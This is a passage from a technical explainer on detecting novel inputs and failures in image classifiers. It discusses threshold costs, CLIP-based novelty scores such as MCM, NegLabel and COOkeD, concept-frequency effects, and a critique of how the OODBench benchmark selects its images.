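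The detector's aim changes this calculation because it changes how many inputs need a flag. If the camera mislabels 2% of its photographs and the detector looks for these errors, 2,000 photographs need a flag. With the same rates as before, the detector raises 1,600 correct flags and 4,900 false ones, so about 25% of its flags are correct. Failure detection can therefore seem much more useful to an operator than detecting new classes, even if the detector is no better.

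### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A low share of correct flags may be acceptable if a miss is serious enough. Let $p$ be the probability that an input needs a flag, $m$ the cost of missing it and $c$ the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the input has an expected cost of $pm$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$. The system should therefore flag the input when

$$p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

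The cost $m$ is close to what Boult and colleagues call regret, since it measures how much worse the system does by carrying on as usual. The table applies the rule to a camera that counts traffic and to the same camera in a self-driving car. The costs are invented, and one unit is the cost of a false alarm in each system:

| Case | Traffic counter: cost of a miss | Flag if $p$ exceeds | Self-driving car: cost of a miss | Flag if $p$ exceeds |
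|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered hatchback | 2 | 33% | 4 | 20% |
| New car model | 0 | Never flag | 0 | Never flag |
| Kangaroo | 2 | 33% | 999 | 0.1% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 0 | Never flag | 99 | 1% |

The altered hatchback and the kangaroo each add one wrong entry to the counter's totals. But the car may hit the kangaroo, or brake suddenly for the light on the truck and be hit from behind. Flagging a new car model that the camera labels correctly helps nobody, because accepting it does no harm in either system.

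The detector from the base-rate example helps the self-driving car but hurts the traffic counter. If all 100 novel inputs are kangaroos, it reduces the car's losses by 80 × 999 = 79,920 units, while false alarms add 4,995. It reduces the traffic counter's losses by only 160 units, and false alarms add the same 4,995. The counter would do better with a much higher threshold or no detector.

The rule requires a probability, but detectors produce scores that nobody has calibrated on the novel inputs the system will receive. Past frequencies can also be misleading for attacks. On most roads nobody has a reason to alter the camera's pictures, but some drivers do at a toll gate where trucks pay more than cars, so $p$ and $m$ are both higher there. An attacker can also choose a moment when the operators don't expect an attack.

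The threshold also depends on how the system responds to a flag. If the self-driving car can slow down slightly instead of handing over control, a false alarm might do a tenth as much harm. The threshold for the traffic light on the truck then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, provided that slowing down still prevents the collision.

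## What is novel to a model trained on web-scale data?

The road camera's engineers chose its four labels and collected its training photographs, so they can check whether kangaroos appear in either. They could instead use CLIP, the network trained on web images and their captions, and give it the four labels without training it further on traffic photographs. The engineers would still have chosen the labels, but somebody else would have collected the training data, and a class could be missing from one but not the other.

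### Classes supplied as text

CLIP has an image encoder, $E_I$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, $E_T$, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar for an image and its own caption. As Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues explain in *COOkeD* (2025), one can turn CLIP into a classifier by writing a phrase $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

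$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\tau\cos(E_I(x),\,E_T(t_k))}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(E_I(x),\,E_T(t_j))}}$$

CLIP learns the scale factor $\tau$ during training, and it was 100 in every version they tested.

Engineers can add a class to CLIP's label set by typing another phrase. If they add "a photo of a kangaroo", kangaroo becomes a known class, although the network has not changed. A novel class for CLIP is therefore one missing from the list of labels it is given, whatever its training data contained.

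The web has many captioned pictures of kangaroos, so CLIP has probably trained on some, but the kangaroo is still a novel class if the list of classes has only four kinds of road user. A class can also be on the list even though CLIP's training covered it badly, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call "zero-shot shift" ("zero-shot" means without training examples for the task). When they gave CLIP the names of 19 categories of satellite image, it labelled 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 99.8% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. On 23 categories of texture, the figures were 56% and 79%.

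### Detecting what is not on the list

The simplest detector for CLIP uses the highest of these probabilities, as with an ordinary classifier. A method called MCM does this with $\tau$ set to 1, because the scale factor affects how well the score separates known classes from new ones. Suppose a pickup truck and a kangaroo have these similarities to the four labels:

| Photograph | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Highest probability, $\tau=100$ | Highest probability, $\tau=1$ |
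|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 98.2% | 27.0% |
| Kangaroo | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 99.0% | 26.1% |

At 100, the result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two best labels. The pickup has a smaller gap because it also resembles a car, so the detector rates the kangaroo as more ordinary. At 1, the gaps to all the labels count about equally, and the detector correctly rates the pickup as more ordinary.

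Another approach is to add candidate labels for things that might turn up. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the label set and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of candidates, softmax runs over both, and the novelty score is the probability that goes to the candidates:

$$s(x)=1-\sum_{k\in\mathcal{Y}}p(k\mid x)$$

If the engineers add "kangaroo" and its similarity to the photograph is 0.29, the four road labels together receive about 0.01% of the probability at $\tau=100$, and the detector flags the picture. If they instead add "teapot" and "violin", with similarities of 0.12 and 0.11, the road labels receive more than 99.9%, and the detector accepts the kangaroo as a pedestrian.

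Candidates can also be too close to the known classes. If someone adds "pickup" and its similarity to the photograph of the pickup is 0.31, the road labels' share drops to about 5%. The detector then flags a vehicle that the camera should have labelled "truck".

Researchers have chosen candidates in several ways. One early test on CIFAR images gave CLIP the names of the new classes and got strong results, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that knowing these names can be an unfair advantage. ZOC, a later method, uses an extra text network to suggest words for each image. NegLabel chooses the WordNet words least similar to the names of the known classes, which should prevent the mistake with the pickup.

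Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared these methods with COOkeD, their own detector. The table gives AUROCs with the same version of CLIP. Each cell gives the result for new classes that resemble the known ones, then the result for those that don't:

| Known classes | MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.91 |
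| Satellite images | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Textures | 0.62 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.98 |

NegLabel's extra words helped detect new classes on ImageNet, including ones similar to the known classes. On satellite images and textures, they helped only with dissimilar new classes and made similar ones harder to detect. One likely reason is that words chosen for being unlike the known classes rarely describe a new class that resembles a known one. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the same method worked for similar classes on ImageNet. CLIP also has to match the words to the images, and its low accuracy on satellite images and textures suggests it does this badly there.

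### Three classifiers in one

COOkeD combines CLIP with two classifiers that have trained on the known classes. One is an ordinary network such as a ResNet. The other, called a probe, is a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. COOkeD averages the three sets of probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as the novelty score:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(k\mid x)=\frac13\big(p_{\text{cls}}(k\mid x)+p_{\text{probe}}(k\mid x)+p_{\text{zero}}(k\mid x)\big)$$

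The order of these steps matters. Suppose each of three classifiers gives the kangaroo a probability of 0.97 for a different label and 0.01 for each of the other three labels. Averaging each classifier's highest probability gives 0.97, which looks ordinary. Averaging the probabilities for each label first gives three labels 0.33 each and an entropy of about 1.14, compared with 0.17 if all three classifiers had agreed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the three classifiers' highest probabilities was consistently the worst option they tried.

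The combination also labels known classes more accurately. With a ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet was 69% for the ordinary network, 75% for the probe, 67% for CLIP with text labels and 77% for all three together. When about 40% of the training labels for CIFAR-100 were wrong, the ordinary network's accuracy was 62% and the combination's was 75%. The errors couldn't affect CLIP's text labels, which don't depend on the training labels.

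COOkeD's main advantage is that it rarely does badly, but one of its components or a rival method sometimes does better. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues scored each system by its highest probability, the probe alone detected held-out satellite categories with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for COOkeD. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, COOkeD averaged 0.85, or 0.88 with a larger version of CLIP. SCALE, which adjusts the features of an ordinary network, averaged 0.89 without using CLIP. COOkeD also has to run two large networks on every image.

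### How rare is rare?

CLIP's training data probably included many of the "new" classes in these tests, such as the plants from iNaturalist. The results therefore show only how well a detector rejects classes left off the list of known classes, as with the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

With so much training data, how often a concept appeared may be more informative than whether it appeared at all. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares the frequency of concepts in pretraining data with how well CLIP models classify and retrieve images of them. Across 16 plots, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency $n$:

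$$\text{performance}\approx a+b\log_{10} n$$

Suppose $b$ is 10 percentage points, so accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points each time the number of training images of it grows tenfold. If CLIP labels a concept with 1,000 training images correctly 40% of the time, it would need 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

The relationship between how common a concept is and how well the model does on it held when the researchers controlled for how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures, so similarity alone doesn't explain it. The relationship also held when they trained on entirely synthetic data, so it isn't peculiar to web images.

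On this evidence, a concept can be more or less novel to CLIP, and the boundary between "seen" and "unseen" matters less than it did for a small training set. But concept frequency misses much of what can be new in an image. Cars are common on the web, but satellite photos of cars may not be. Trucks and traffic lights can both be common while a traffic light on a truck is rare.

Often only the developer can count what is in a model's training data. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 openly released vision-language models and could use only 50 to check for overlap with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It excluded the rest because their developers had not fully listed the training data or had not used COCO. It lists the use of COCO as unknown for five families of models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3.

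### How OODBench chooses its images

Lin and colleagues argue that novelty for such models can't be defined as belonging to a category missing from the training data, because the categories on the web are open-ended. They propose to count an object as novel if training hasn't linked it to its name well enough. They expect the link to be weak for objects incidental to a scene and for unusual forms of an object, such as a cake-shaped skateboard.

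They started with labelled photographs from COCO, from LVIS, which has finer-grained labels, and from two collections of street scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. Each item pairs a photograph with one category that it contains. CLIP and BLIP-2, another model of images and text, score how well each category matches the photograph. If $S(x,c)$ is the score of the correct category $c$, the item counts as out-of-distribution when

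$$S(x,c)<0.05\qquad\text{or}\qquad S(x,c)<\max_{c'\neq c}S(x,c')$$

The first condition catches weak matches, and the second catches pictures that score higher for another category. An item is "simple" if only one of the two models flags it and "hard" if both do.

As written, the second condition flags all but one of the categories in any picture, because only one can have the highest score. Suppose a street photograph shows a large car and a small bicycle, and CLIP gives "car" 0.7 and "bicycle" 0.2. The bicycle counts as out-of-distribution because the car scores higher, even if nothing about the bicycle is unusual.

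The benchmark has about 40,000 questions. For each item, a model has to answer both "Does this image contain a bicycle?" and "Does this image not contain a bicycle?", so always answering yes earns 50%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Ordinary items | Simple items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
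| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

These models are much older than the best ones of late 2026, so the table doesn't show how current models would do. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy always falls from simple to hard items, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard items than on the simple ones.

They also asked harder questions about images that contained two categories. GPT-4o correctly identified whether an object was present in 95% of ordinary items and 76% of hard ones, and counted objects correctly in 48% and 36%. Prompting models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini's accuracy on hard yes-or-no items rose from 64% to 73%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items fell from 92% to 78%. Larger models were not reliably better either, just as many new classes still went undetected with DINOv2's features. The smallest Qwen2-VL model outperformed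 one more than three times its size on hard items from three of the four collections.

The scoring adds some noise because it is based only on whether the answer contains "yes" or "no". GPT-4o was asked whether a picture of a room did not contain a book, and its answer was "No, the image does not contain a book." The room did contain a book, so "no" counts as correct even though the rest of the sentence is wrong.

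### Novelty or difficulty?

A distant car that covers a few pixels is hard to recognize but not new. A kangaroo that fills the picture may be easy to recognize, even for a model trained on few kangaroos. OODBench would probably flag the car and accept the kangaroo, because CLIP would give the car a low score.

The results on LVIS suggest that difficulty explains much of the drop. On its hard items, GPT-4o's accuracy was 42% and Gemini's was 35%, both below chance. A model that fails to notice an object will wrongly answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so we would expect scores below 50% if models often overlook the objects. One example asks about sunglasses in a picture of a baseball player.

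Lin and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that they measure more than difficulty, including a check for overlap with training data. They applied their criterion to COCO's training photographs, then searched the captions and other annotations that each of the 50 models had trained on. An item counted as overlapping if any annotation of its photograph named the category. With 95% confidence, the overlap was at most 5% for 49 models and at most 2% for 27. They infer that the items would be out-of-distribution for at least 89% of comparable models.

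This check doesn't show that the objects were new. For example, a training photograph of a kitchen may have captions that mention the table but not the book on a shelf. The check then counts the book as unseen, even though the model trained on that photograph and on many others with captions about books. The 89% figure also treats the 50 models as independent, but many are different sizes or versions of the same model.

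To extend the result to the benchmark, Lin and colleagues show that its COCO items are statistically indistinguishable from the items they selected in the training photographs. But this similarity is evidence against calling the benchmark's items out-of-distribution in the usual sense.

They couldn't search the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, so they compared behaviour instead. Both models lost about as much accuracy on the flagged items as open models did. However, any difficult set of images could lower every model's accuracy, even one showing familiar objects too small to make out.

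The third argument rests on a direct comparison between OODBench and difficult images. Lin and colleagues used YOLOv8, an object detector, to collect COCO objects that it classified with low confidence. Only 206 of OODBench's 5,079 hard items from COCO, about 4%, were in this collection. Accuracy fell by 6 to 33 percentage points on the detector's difficult objects, depending on the model, and by 12 to 28 points on OODBench's hard items. Models that lost the most accuracy on one set tended to lose less on the other.

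This is good evidence that the two sets differ, but each set depends on what particular models find difficult. The YOLOv8 set contains objects the detector was uncertain about, so it can leave out objects the detector missed. The OODBench set contains objects whose correct names CLIP and BLIP-2 ranked low. The low overlap could just mean that these models have trouble with different objects.

Lin and colleagues also used difficulty to design the benchmark. They tried selecting items with one to four scoring models, and the models under test generally did worst on items selected by two. They took this to mean that two scoring models came closest to identifying what is truly out-of-distribution, though a harder test isn't necessarily a more novel one.

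OODBench is therefore closer to a test of failure detection than of novelty. It finds pictures in which two models connect an object only weakly with its name, and other models often fail on those pictures too. To separate novelty from difficulty, a test would need objects of equal size and visibility, some common in the training data and some rare. If accuracy were lower on the rare ones, size and visibility couldn't explain the difference.

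### The four kinds when the labels are a prompt

The definition of a perturbation changes least for a model trained on web-scale data, because a change of 4/255 per pixel value is the same size whatever the model trained on. But a perturbation must also leave the correct answer unchanged, and whether it does depends on the question. For example, "car" is still the correct label for a slightly blurred photo of a car, but the blur can change the answer to "Can you read the number plate?"

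Whether a class is novel now depends on the prompt. If the engineers ask CLIP to choose among four road users, the kangaroo is new. If they ask a larger model the open question "What is on the road?", there is no list of classes that could leave the kangaroo out. Lin and colleagues' objection to defining novelty by categories is strong for open questions like this one, but weaker for a system that can act on only four labels, because the kangaroo is outside that system's task even if the model could name the animal.

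An image is a novel instance if it belongs to a known class, which the prompt determines, and is absent from the training data. When the training data is undisclosed, outsiders can't check the second condition. Engineers can instead measure novelty against a reference collection they choose, such as the past year's photographs from the same camera. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, this collection would be the camera's experience. A new car model can then be novel relative to the collection even if CLIP was trained on pictures of it.

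A novel relation is a separate kind of novelty only as long as the labels name single objects. If the question is "Is the traffic light on a pole?", the relation is part of the answer, and a model that overlooks it gets the answer wrong. Deciding whether a relation is rare still requires a collection of images in which to count it, just as CoOD needs training images to compare the positions of an object's parts. A traffic light on a truck may be common in web photographs of roadworks but new in the images from a particular road camera.
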